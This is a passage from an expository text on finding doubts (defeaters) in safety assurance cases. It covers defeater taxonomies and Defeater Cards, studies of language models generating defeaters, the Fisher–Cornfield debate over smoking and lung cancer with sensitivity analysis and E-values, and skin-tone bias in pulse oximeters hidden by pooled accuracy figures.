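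This is an undercutting doubt about a measurement, because the controllers could report "signal present" whether or not the protection is working, just as a Nimrod could have flown for 30 years with or without a dangerous duct. The CERN analysts asked their question because their method required them to list ways each claim could fail, whereas the method on the Nimrod was to collect documents showing that the aircraft was safe.

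The contrast suggests that the eliminative method works better, but does not prove it. A ministry and its contractor wrote the Nimrod case for an ageing aircraft, while a group of researchers and safety engineers wrote the Large Hadron Collider case for a scientific machine. The two teams differed in skill, time and incentives as well as in method. The count of 103 defeaters also does not measure safety, because an analyst can always split one doubt into three.

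### A list of fallacies

The CERN analysts had to think of their doubts themselves. Several groups have tried to make this easier by giving reviewers a list to work through.

In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* adopts it and adds an example for each of its 18 fallacies, mostly about small drones. The fallacies fall into three groups, which a reviewer can apply to one step of an argument at a time:

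1. Relevance: does the reason bear on the conclusion? "Use the newest-looking battery" fails, because a battery's appearance reveals little about its health.
2. Acceptability: is the reason itself clear and credible? "The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly" fails because it only restates the claim.
3. Sufficiency: is there enough evidence, and has anyone left some out? Two one-minute flights do not show that a battery will last for eight minutes.

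The Nimrod's 30 years meet the first test but not the third. The closest label for this failure is "arguing from ignorance", which means treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false.

Labels can also mislead reviewers. The taxonomy's example of the gambler's fallacy is someone calling a drone safe because its last 100 flights went well. But the gambler's fallacy is the belief that past random events affect future ones, as when a gambler thinks red is due after a run of black. Inferring a low failure rate from 100 good flights is a different kind of reasoning, and the flights are some evidence of safety, though not enough for a strong claim. A reviewer who applied the label strictly would discard that evidence.

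### Seven classes of defeater

Fallacies are only one of the seven classes in the 2025 taxonomy by Usman Gohar and colleagues at Iowa State University. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

| Class | Where the doubt lies | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The reasoning | The drone gets a signal on the ground, so it will get one in the air |
| Contextual | Conditions of use, faults, human error | Strong wind drains the battery faster than planned |
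| Evidence validity | Data, tests and measurements | The tests that set the wind limit included no turbulence |
| Requirements | What the designers asked for | The diagnostics do not check the radio |
| Structural | The design | There is no backup transmitter |
| Adversarial | Deliberate interference | Someone jams the radio |
| Uncertainty | Chance and gaps in knowledge | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector |

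Confounding and bias would mostly belong under evidence validity. Gohar and colleagues divide that class into four types, which they illustrate with the claim that winds in the flying area are within the drone's limits. A machine-learning model that predicts the wind may not have been trained on data from areas with tall buildings. Wind conditions may have changed since the data was collected. The metric used to set the limit may not account for the airframe's ageing. The tests may have left out turbulent wind.

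These are useful prompts, but none of the four subtypes mentions confounding. Suppose a reviewer uses them to check the invented pedestrian detector and asks whether the tests covered both night and day. They did for both detectors, so the reviewer could tick that box and still miss that the new detector ran mostly by day and the old one mostly by night. To catch this, the list would need another question about what else differed between the two groups being compared.

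The gap may exist because the taxonomy draws on a narrow set of sources. Gohar and colleagues searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 and often found partial assurance cases that mentioned no defeaters. They used six safety arguments from ten papers, including drone arguments of their own. Two of the researchers labelled each defeater independently, then reconciled their labels. The team warns that the classes overlap and that a list built from existing literature may favour familiar doubts over new ones. They tried the taxonomy on an assurance case they were developing for a system that authorises drone flights, but left tests with other users to future work.

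### Defeater Cards

A doubt that one team finds can't help the next team unless someone records how it arose. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and a partly different group of colleagues propose a standard form for that record. They reviewed 46 papers, including some from neighbouring fields such as AI model documentation, and derived 16 criteria for what a record should contain.

Three criteria cover how someone found the defeater, what prompted the search, and which version of the system it applies to. Two more cover the contributors' expertise and a record of their input. Five cover the reasons for the doubt, its assumptions, its severity and likelihood, the conditions in which it applies, and the component it affects. Another four cover the answer's limits, its reliability, the remaining risk, and what should cause the team to look again. The last two require keeping the exchange of objections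 and replies and tracking the decision.

The card arranges all this under six questions. For the confounder in the detector trials, a shortened card might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The difference in miss rates could come from the light; found by comparing crew rosters with trial logs |
| Who? | A test engineer, checked by a statistician |
| When? | After the June track trials, before the release decision |
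| Where? | The step from "fewer missed dummies" to "less likely to miss a pedestrian" |
| Why? | Crews mostly ran the new detector by day, when both detectors miss less |
| How? | Rerun with both crews driving both cars; reopen if the shifts change; rain still untested |

The entry about reopening the question might have been the most useful for the Nimrod. If a card for H73 had named any fuel leak near the duct as a trigger, a leak in service would have prompted engineers to return to the unfinished assessment. But a card cannot make anyone act, and somebody has to have the doubt before anyone can fill in a card. Gohar and colleagues tried the format on two systems and again left user studies for later.

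### Language models as a source of doubts

Someone still has to apply a checklist. Since 2023, researchers have tried to generate the doubts themselves with large language models, which can produce dozens in minutes.

*CoDefeater* used GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Gohar and Lutz told it to act as an expert safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, with no examples and no description of the system. The claims came from the CERN case and a smaller case about a drone's battery. Two researchers then compared the model's answers with the defeaters human analysts had written.

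The model fully reproduced more than half of the defeaters that humans had identified and partly reproduced more than a third. It missed 17, or fewer than 15%. When asked for further doubts about the drone battery, it gave five that the researchers judged feasible and had not thought of, including that the drone might have to keep dodging birds. It also gave redundant and far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints.

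The missed defeaters matter more than their number suggests. Gohar and Lutz found that the model had difficulty with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption, and one it missed was whether 10 MHz was the right signal. A confounder usually goes unnoticed because of this kind of assumption, for instance that two sets of trials took place in similar conditions. The model was also given only the wording of each claim, which could not have revealed the crew rosters.

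Matching a human list is also a weak test because it does not count the useless suggestions that an engineer must read. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, came closer to measuring those. They generated 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, the CERN one and one for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. The developers of the cases confirmed 25% of them, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. An engineer would therefore have to read and set aside roughly three defeaters for each useful one.

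Reviewers also checked whether each defeater specified what was wrong, where in the case, and why it mattered. According to Viger (2025), in slides with the same title, about 52% specified all three, and about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners, and about 30% came only from the model.

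Viger argues that using a model to find defeaters is fairly safe, even though the model is unreliable. If a model writes the safety argument, its mistakes can create false confidence, whereas a mistaken defeater creates false doubt, which wastes an engineer's time. This holds as long as people keep looking for defeaters themselves. Graydon and Lehman worry that they may not, since people are tempted to think less carefully when a task is automated, and supervising a machine's output is a different task from doing the analysis. A long list of machine-generated doubts, all marked as resolved, could even make a case look better examined than it is.

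### An attempt to score the doubts automatically

Sorting good suggestions from bad takes so much time that Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate it. They used the ratings from the study of the cruise-control and CERN cases, in which two reviewers scored each part of a defeater as 0 (missing or unsuitable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable).

The reviewers often disagreed. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce:

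κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, when they rated the explanations of why each doubt about the cruise control mattered. Both gave mostly 2s, so they would have agreed on 57% by chance, and kappa was slightly below zero. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.442.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored alike, and tested it on those where they had differed on at least one part. The program turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and learnt which patterns went with which score. It achieved an average F1 of 0.84. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a label is right with how many of the items that deserve it receive it.)

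The 0.84 is little evidence that the program can tell a good defeater from a poor one. That figure appears to count a score as correct if the score matches either reviewer. Against one reviewer at a time, the same type of program reached only 0.43 to 0.69. It also gave a 2 to nearly everything, including 47 of 50 CERN defeaters for the part on what was wrong and 46 of 50 for the part on why it mattered. The published counts and kappas imply that a program that always answered 2 would have matched at least one reviewer on 83% to 96% of the defeaters, depending on the case and the part.

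Even a perfect version would only predict how reviewers rate the wording. A defeater can be specific, reasonable and false, as the suspicion about the track's clock was, so someone still has to check the records.

### Whether defeater analysis makes systems safer

Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, eight of which studied how well the models performed. Some quizzed a model on notation, some checked whether it could reproduce what people had written, and some compared models or prompts. None measured whether a system became safer. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, for example, Khakzad Shahandashti (2024) put 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to GPT-4 Turbo. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers to such quizzes are in online manuals. They conclude that the studies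 up to May 2025 had not shown that the models are effective for this work.

The case for defeater analysis by people also rests mainly on argument and examples. Comparing the accident records of companies that use it with those that do not would be a poor test, because carefulness may confound the results. Careful companies may be both more likely to adopt the analysis and less likely to have accidents.

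A controlled experiment could avoid this. Researchers could plant known faults in several assurance cases, including confounded comparisons and biased samples. They could then randomly assign reviewers to search for defeaters, carry out an ordinary safety analysis or work from a checklist, and count the planted faults each group found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it took. None of the studies described above ran such an experiment. Graydon and Lehman suggest the checklist as an alternative worth testing, since a list of common defeaters might give people much of what a language model offers. Even if one group did clearly better, the experiment would show only that its method finds more faults in documents. It would be much harder to establish whether the finished systems hurt fewer people, because serious accidents are rare.

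## Smoking and lung cancer: ruling out an unmeasured confounder

In the pedestrian-detector example, a reviewer could confirm her suspicion by reading the crew rosters. In the 1950s, critics of the research on smoking and lung cancer proposed a confounder that nobody could yet measure. The reply led to sensitivity analysis, a general method for calculating how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a result.

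### The claim and its evidence

The claim is that smoking cigarettes causes lung cancer. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) discusses two suspected causes of the rise in lung cancer, tobacco and air pollution from cars, tarred roads, gasworks and coal fires. Cigarette smoking had increased greatly over the previous 50 years, but so had some of the pollution, so the timing did not show which was responsible. There was little direct evidence, though in Germany in 1939 Müller had found only 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer.

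Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned about 1,500 hospital patients with lung cancer and a similar number with other illnesses. Cigarette smokers, especially heavy smokers, were more common among the cancer patients. Other researchers followed healthy people over time. According to Abraham Lilienfeld's *The Case Against the Cigarette*, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 American men for 44 months. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* (2010) gives the men's lung cancer death rates as 104 per 100,000 a year among smokers and 10 among non-smokers.

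The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is about 10.7 when calculated from the unrounded rates. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.02 to 14.36, far above the value of 1 that would mean no difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

### Fisher's genotype

R. A. Fisher was a leading statistician and geneticist, and, as StatsChat (2013), a statistics blog, notes, a heavy smoker. In letters to the *British Medical Journal*, Fisher (1957), in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, offered two other explanations. Early, unnoticed inflammation in the lungs might lead people to smoke for comfort. Or a person's genotype, meaning their particular set of genes, might influence both smoking and cancer:

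```
          genotype
         /        \
        v          v
    smoking     lung cancer
```

Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, thought a common cause was the more likely explanation, but did not claim to have proved it. In an assurance case, his objection might read: "Smokers could die of lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers even if smoking caused none of the deaths, because a genotype might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer." This is an undercutting defeater because it challenges the inference from the death rates to the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, not the death rates themselves.

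More studies of the same kind would not answer Fisher's objection. He had read that nineteen investigations agreed with Doll and Hill, and he called them "mere repetitions". He also dismissed the findings that heavy smokers had more lung cancer than light smokers and that people who quit had less than those who continued. A genotype that made people want to smoke might also affect how much they smoked and whether they could stop.

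Fisher did have evidence for the left-hand arrow in the diagram, from genotype to smoking. Identical twins share a genotype, while non-identical twins share only part of one, so if genes influence smoking, identical twins should be more alike in their smoking habits. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (Fisher, 1958) reported on male twins in Germany. A critic in *New Scientist* suggested that identical twins might copy each other, and *Cancer and Smoking* (Fisher, 1958) answered with data on female twins from Britain. About half of the identical pairs in that data had grown up apart.

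| Twins | Pairs | Pairs with clearly different smoking habits |
|---|---|---|
| German men, identical | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| German men, non-identical | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| British women, identical | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| British women, non-identical | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| British women, identical, separated at or soon after birth | 27 | 4 (15%) |
| British women, identical, brought up together | 26 | 5 (19%) |

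The separated twins were no less alike in their smoking habits than the others, which counts against the idea that twins copy each other. Fisher had only indirect support for the right-hand arrow, from genes to lung cancer. Strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, and people with blood group A get stomach cancer more often. He had no evidence of a gene that affected both smoking and lung cancer, and he never said how strong its effects would have to be.

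Genes also could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common over 50 years. Fisher conceded this but saw no reason why the rise over time should have the same cause as the difference between smokers and non-smokers. He added that lung cancer was rising faster in men, although smoking had increased more among women. This is weak evidence against smoking as the cause if lung cancer takes decades to appear, because many of the women had started smoking recently.

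Doll and Hill's cancer patients were less likely than the other patients to say they inhaled, the opposite of what one would expect if smoke in the lungs causes cancer. Doll and Hill thought the patients had probably misunderstood the question. Fisher complained that they then omitted the question from a questionnaire to British doctors, who would have understood it.

### Cornfield's inequality

In 1959, the biostatistician Jerome Cornfield and five coauthors replied to the critics in *Smoking and lung cancer*. They calculated how unevenly a hidden characteristic X would have to be spread between smokers and non-smokers to produce the whole association between smoking and lung cancer.

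Suppose that smoking has no effect. A share p₁ of smokers have X, and so do a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers. X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g, and r is the risk for people without X. The average risks are then:

- smokers: r × [1 + p₁(g − 1)]
- non-smokers: r × [1 + p₀(g − 1)]

The observed risk ratio, RR, is the first line divided by the second. The r cancels, and the equation rearranges to a slightly simpler form than the one Cornfield and colleagues used:

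p₁/p₀ = RR + (RR − 1) / [p₀(g − 1)]

If X raises the risk and smokers have the higher rate, everything after the plus sign is positive. Therefore

p₁/p₀ > RR

To explain the whole association, X must be more than RR times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, however dangerous it is. If X were the only cause of lung cancer, the risk ratio would equal p₁/p₀. If smoking has no effect, people without X are equally likely to get lung cancer whether or not they smoke, so their cases can only bring the risk ratio closer to 1.

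*Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that Cornfield and colleagues used a risk ratio of about 9 for smokers against non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers had Fisher's genotype, more than 45% of smokers would need to have it to explain that ratio, however much the genotype multiplied the risk. If it multiplied the risk by 20, the full equation gives 87%. If more than one non-smoker in nine had the genotype, it could not explain the association, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it.

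For heavy smokers the ratio was about 60, so the genotype would have to be more than 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers. A genotype might still explain the figures for heavy smokers, but it would have to be far more unevenly spread than the main association requires. Fisher was therefore wrong to treat those figures as a restatement of the main association.

Researchers could compare this requirement with characteristics they had measured. In a study by Lilienfeld, 18 of 903 smokers and 7 of 903 non-smokers said that they very often felt like smashing things for no good reason. This "bad temper" was the neurotic trait most strongly associated with smoking, but it was only 2.6 times as common among smokers. Even if it caused lung cancer, it could not have produced a risk ratio of 9.

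The inequality does not rule out the existence of a sufficiently uneven characteristic. To rule one out, Cornfield and colleagues relied on a judgement, which Schield quotes from their abstract: "no such agent has been found or suggested." Fisher had suggested a genotype, but not a particular gene with effects of the necessary size.

The same sentence of the abstract contains a different condition, that X must be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as smoking is. This is also true, but Poole points out that Cornfield and colleagues did not prove it. Others proved it later.

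### The largest distortion a confounder can cause

Each of these conditions looks at one arrow in Fisher's diagram and allows the other to be as strong as anyone likes. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined them. Let a be the number of times more common the confounder is among exposed people (here, smokers) than among unexposed people, and let b be the number of times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The most by which it can inflate the risk ratio is

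ab / (a + b − 1)

For a confounder that people either have or lack, this follows from the two average risks above. With p₁ = a × p₀ and g = b, the confounder inflates the risk ratio by

[1 + a p₀(b − 1)] / [1 + p₀(b − 1)]

This grows with p₀, which cannot exceed 1/a because at that point every smoker has the confounder. Setting p₀ = 1/a gives the maximum, b / [1 + (b − 1)/a] = ab / (a + b − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele proved that the limit also holds for confounders with many levels, for several confounders together, and for a confounder whose effect differs between smokers and non-smokers. In those cases a is the largest ratio for any level of the confounder. b is the larger of two ratios, one for smokers and one for non-smokers, each of which is the highest risk at any level divided by the lowest. Cornfield's inequality is the special case in which b is infinite, since the limit is then a.

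Dividing the observed risk ratio by the limit gives the smallest true risk ratio compatible with that confounder. Consider a genotype that is 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 10.73. It only just reaches the older thresholds for Hammond and Horn's result. The limit is

10.73 × 10.73 / (10.73 + 10.73 − 1) = 5.63

and 10.73/5.63 is 1.91. Even with such a genotype, smoking would still nearly double the risk.

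Some researchers use a looser rule. *The impossible confounder*, a study of COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that a × b be at least as large as the observed ratio. By that test, a confounder with a and b both equal to 3.3 might explain the whole of 10.73, though it could inflate a risk ratio by a factor of no more than 1.9. The looser rule never wrongly rules out a confounder, but it fails to rule out many that the better formula would.

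### The E-value, for strong and weak associations

To summarise the result in one number, suppose that a and b are equal. The smallest value at which they could explain away the whole association is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Statisticians now call this the E-value. It comes from setting x²/(2x − 1) equal to RR and solving for x.

| Association | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| An invented weak association | 1.3 | 1.92 |
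| Smoking and coronary artery disease (Hammond and Horn) | 1.7 | 2.79 |
| Old against new pedestrian detector, all trials | 3.03 | 5.52 |
| Smoking and lung cancer (Hammond and Horn) | 10.73 | 20.95 |

Fisher's genotype would therefore have to be about 21 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and make lung cancer about 21 times as likely. If one figure were lower, the other would have to be higher. For example, a genotype 15 times as common among smokers would have to make lung cancer 35 times as likely. Using the lower end of the confidence interval, 8.02, to allow for chance gives an E-value of 15.52.

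An association of 1.3 is much easier to explain away. A confounder that is twice as common among exposed people and doubles their risk could produce an association of up to 1.33. Many ordinary differences in income, diet or age could be that large. If the confidence interval started at 1.1, a confounder that was 1.43 times as common among exposed people and multiplied their risk by 1.43 could bring the lower end down to 1.

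A confounder of that strength would not necessarily overturn the result, because the formula assumes the most damaging prevalence, with every exposed person having the confounder. Bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers, so by the formula it would need to multiply the risk by only 1.6 to explain a ratio of 1.3. But only 2% of smokers were bad-tempered. Given how common bad temper actually was among smokers and non-smokers, it would have to multiply the risk by about 31.

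Poole gives a real example of a weaker association, where the risk ratio alone was too small to rule out a confounder. Smokers died of coronary artery disease at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, but bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers. Because 2.6 is larger than 1.7, Cornfield's inequality could not exclude bad temper as the explanation, and Lilienfeld thought that something like it might be responsible.

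Subtracting the risks instead of dividing them rules out bad temper as the explanation for the link between smoking and heart disease. Poole estimates that about 3.2% of smokers and 1.9% of non-smokers died of heart disease during Hammond and Horn's study, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. For a confounder to account for a difference in risk, its prevalence must differ between the groups by at least as much. Bad temper was only 1.2 points more common among smokers, so it could not explain the whole difference even if everyone with the trait had died of heart disease and nobody else had. Poole suspects that Cornfield's preference for ratios delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General did not state without qualification until 1979.

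### Later evidence on the genotype

Comparing identical twins when only one of them smokes tests Fisher's idea more directly than his own test did. If genotype explains the whole association between smoking and lung cancer, both twins should have the same risk of the disease, because they have the same genotype. If smoking causes lung cancer, the twins who smoke should get it more often.

Fisher's own data included far too few twin pairs with different smoking habits to compare their deaths from lung cancer. Even if all 12 such pairs of German men had consisted of a smoker and a non-smoker, the 12 smokers would have had about one death from lung cancer every 80 years at Hammond and Horn's rate.

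According to StatsChat, later twin studies, and studies that measured genes directly, found that genetic differences contributed too little to lung cancer to explain the correlation. Genes may still have some influence on both smoking and cancer, but that influence would have to be enormous for Fisher's explanation to hold.

Critics in the 1950s could still call the results of animal experiments inconsistent, but StatsChat reports that later work, including experiments on beagles at Duke University, showed that smoking could cause cancer. Researchers decided which dogs would smoke, so a gene for wanting to smoke could not have affected the comparison. These experiments do not show how large the effect is in people, so human studies are still necessary.

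### What the E-value leaves out

An E-value measures how strong a confounder would need to be to explain a result, but not how likely such a confounder is to exist. The overall miss rates of the two pedestrian detectors have an E-value of 5.52. But the old detector ran at night nine times as often as the new one, and darkness made the old detector's miss rate ten times as high. A confounder with a = 9 and b = 10 can produce a ratio of up to 5, more than enough to explain the observed 3.03. Only someone who knew how the crews worked could tell that such a strong confounder was likely. Vandenbroucke makes the general point in *The history of confounding* that researchers bring almost all of the reasoning about confounding to the data.

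Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge part of this problem. They explain that "without assumptions" in their title covers only statements about how strong a confounder would have to be. Anyone who then claims that the real confounder is no stronger than some figure has made an assumption and must defend it.

The method also does not account for biased selection or measurement. If doctors had recorded lung cancer more readily in patients they knew to be smokers, the risk ratio and the E-value calculated from it would both be too high. Ding and VanderWeele say that their formula covers only unmeasured confounding.

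Other doubts therefore need different tests. Joseph Berkson, another critic of the smoking research, argued that the way people entered the studies might have selected unusually healthy non-smokers. Cornfield and colleagues reasoned that if this were the explanation, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should narrow over time, but for lung cancer it widened.

Researchers may also report E-values out of habit. The E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so every study with a risk ratio of 1.3 has an E-value of 1.92, however much thought the researchers gave to confounders. Readers may mistake the E-value for an extra check when it is the same result on another scale.

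Ding and VanderWeele's advice partly guards against this. They prefer a table showing how much of the effect would remain for many values of a and b, including severe ones. At a minimum, they want every observational study to report the single threshold for both the estimate and its confidence interval. That would make it harder for researchers to ignore confounding, but a universal requirement could also lead them to do the calculation without thinking about it. The table is useful only if somebody compares it with real candidate confounders, as Lilienfeld did with bad temper.

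### Recording the answer to Fisher's doubt

The doubt that "some genotype might explain this" is hard to refute as it stands, because another gene always remains to be examined. With the formula, an assurance case could split the doubt into two defeaters by the strength of the genotype. The first is that a genotype with a and b both below 15.52 explains the whole association, and the case could mark it as refuted, using the lower end of the confidence interval. The second is that a stronger genotype explains it, and the twin and genetic studies would be the evidence against that. For a risk ratio of 1.3, the formula would refute far less, and the case would rely mostly on other evidence.

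Whether a confounder defeats a claim also depends on exactly what is claimed. A genotype with a and b both equal to 3 could reduce the risk ratio from 10.73 to 5.96, which is not enough to explain away the association between smoking and lung cancer. It would not defeat the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, but somebody would have to rule it out before claiming that smoking multiplies the risk by at least eight.

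## Pulse oximeters: a bias hidden by an average

A pulse oximeter is a sensor, usually clipped to a fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, its readings helped determine who received care, including who was admitted to hospital, according to the Star Tribune. A company normally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical oximeter in the United States, and its case for clearance includes a claim about accuracy. That claim concerns the overall error across everyone in a test, so it can be true even if the device regularly reads too high for some of them.

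### How light becomes a reading

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Without oxygen it absorbs far more red light, which is why blood from a vein looks dark. In infrared light the difference is smaller and runs the other way. An oximeter shines both kinds of light through the finger and measures what comes out. Skin, bone and veins absorb a nearly constant amount, while each heartbeat pushes in arterial blood that absorbs a little more. For each kind of light the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then it compares the two results:

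R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

A textbook approximation turns this into a saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen:

SpO₂ ≈ 110 − 25R

SpO₂ is the oximeter's estimate of saturation, and SaO₂ is the saturation that a laboratory machine measures in arterial blood. An R of 0.6 gives an SpO₂ of 95%. Manufacturers use their own curves, which they obtain by lowering healthy volunteers' blood oxygen and matching R to blood samples.

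Skin colour can affect the reading because melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs shorter red wavelengths more strongly than longer ones. If it blocked half the light at every red wavelength, it would halve AC_red and DC_red alike, and R would stay the same. But a red light-emitting diode produces a band of wavelengths, so the light that gets through the melanin has a slightly longer wavelength on average. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less at this longer wavelength, so the red pulse is too weak, R is too small and the reading is too high. For example, R should be 0.88 at a true saturation of 88%, and a fall to 0.80 would produce a reading of 90%. The error should grow as saturation drops, because more of the haemoglobin is then without oxygen. Darker skin also lets less light through, which makes the signal noisier. A curve based mainly on light-skinned volunteers would not correct for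 any of these effects.

### The accuracy claim and its test

The usual measure of error is called Arms, for "accuracy root mean square". Testers subtract each SaO₂ from the SpO₂ taken at the same moment, square the differences, average the squares over every pair and every participant, and take the square root. The result combines two sorts of error:

Arms² = (mean error)² + (standard deviation of the errors)²

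The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance for manufacturers, gives a typical specification as an Arms below 3 percentage points for saturations from 70% to 100%. At that limit, about a third of readings are more than 3 points out if the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

The tests behind such claims could be very small. The FDA's previous guidance, from 2013, recommended at least 10 participants, at least two of them with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. The Star Tribune reports that the recommended share of participants with dark skin was 15%.

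Suppose 15% of the readings in a trial come from people with dark skin, and the oximeter reads 3 percentage points too high for them on average.

| Group | Share of readings | Mean error | Standard deviation | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 85% | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Darker skin | 15% | +3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Everyone | 100% | +0.45 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The bottom line comes from averaging the squares:

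√(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × 13) = √5.35 ≈ 2.3

The device passes comfortably overall, though it fails among people with darker skin. It would still pass if its error in that group were much larger, because with 85% of the readings at an Arms of 2, the pooled Arms stays under 3 until the smaller group's Arms reaches about 6.1.

The difference can be serious for a patient. Suppose someone's true saturation is 87% and a nurse would find any reading of 92% or more reassuring. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a reassuring reading is about 0.6% for a patient with lighter skin and 16% for one with darker skin.

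A reviewer who checked the pooled figure of 2.3 would find it correct. The defeater undercuts the inference from "accurate over all participants" to "accurate for each group of patients".

### How many people the smaller group needs

Two dark-skinned volunteers could not have exposed this device. Repeated readings from one person tend to err in the same direction, so extra readings are a poor substitute for extra people. Suppose the errors vary by 1.5 points between people and by about 1.3 points between readings from the same person. (The squares, 2.25 and 1.75, add up to the 2² in the table.) With 20 readings each, the variance of one person's average error is

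2.25 + 1.75/20 ≈ 2.34

which is a standard deviation of 1.53. With two people, the 95% margin around the group's mean error of 3 is 2.1 points either way, and that assumes the testers already know how much people vary.

A group whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 breaks the 3-point limit once its mean error exceeds √(3² − 2²), or 2.24. The trial therefore has to tell a true mean error of 3 from one of 2.24, a gap of 0.76. For an 80% chance of doing so at the usual 5% significance level, the smaller group needs roughly

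(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.34 / 0.76² ≈ 32 people

A correction for small samples raises this to 34. The whole trial then needs about 227 people if the group makes up 15% of the participants, or 136 if it makes up 25%. Taking 200 readings from each person instead of 20 would only reduce the 34 to 33.

### What hospital records showed

In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison based on patients rather than volunteers. Hospitals often take a blood sample from someone who is also wearing an oximeter, so their records contain paired readings. Sjoding's team collected pairs of readings taken no more than 10 minutes apart. One set came from adults who were receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020, and the other from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

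They counted how often the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96% while the blood sample showed less than 88%. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, or hidden low oxygen.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan: patients in the full set | 276 | 1,333 |
| Michigan: hidden low oxygen | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals: patients in the full set | 1,050 | 7,342 |
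| 178 hospitals: hidden low oxygen | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

The rate was about three times as high among Black patients in both sets. The 95% confidence interval for the 11.7% figure is 8.5% to 16.0%. This is wider than it would be for 749 independent readings, because many patients gave more than one reading.

Later studies mostly found a gap in the same direction, though often a smaller one. Henry and colleagues studied more than 26,000 adults in intensive care or surgery at three American medical centres. NEJM Journal Watch reports that Black patients were still more likely to have hidden low oxygen after adjustment for possible confounders. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* gives the rates as 6.2% for Black patients, 3.6% for White patients and 6.6% for Asian and American Indian patients.

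The same review includes a study by Burnett and colleagues of readings taken during surgery. The mean error was only 0.8 points higher for Black patients than for White patients, but the standard deviation was 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for White patients. Some of the danger may therefore come from readings that are more erratic as well as too high, and comparing mean errors would miss this extra variation.

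By contrast, *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2022) found a negligible difference in tests that lowered the saturation of 75 healthy Black and White volunteers from 100% to 70%. The mean error was −0.20 points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for White volunteers. Barker and Wilson are executives of Masimo, which makes the oximeter, and this is a reason for caution. But they say the company calibrated the device on nearly equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned people, which makes the result plausible. It does not contradict the hospital data, which came from sick patients and probably from several makes of oximeter.

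### Other explanations for the gap

Oxygen saturation can change within 10 minutes, so some cases of hidden low oxygen may reflect a real change between the two measurements. This would inflate the rate in both groups, but it could create a gap between them only if the delay were longer for Black patients or their oxygen were less stable. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* covers 1,061 patients, with a median delay of 4 minutes in both groups. The rate of hidden low oxygen was still 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for White children, so delay is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

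Recorded race is a rougher measure than skin tone because people of one race vary widely in skin colour. This usually makes an effect of pigment look smaller. For example, if hidden low oxygen occurred in 16% of patients with dark skin and 4% of those with light skin, and if 80% of patients recorded as Black and 10% of those recorded as White had dark skin, the rates by recorded race would be 13.6% and 5.2%. The fourfold difference would appear as a ratio of 2.6. Race may also be associated with illness or treatment, so these records can show that oximeters work less well for Black patients without showing that pigment is the reason.

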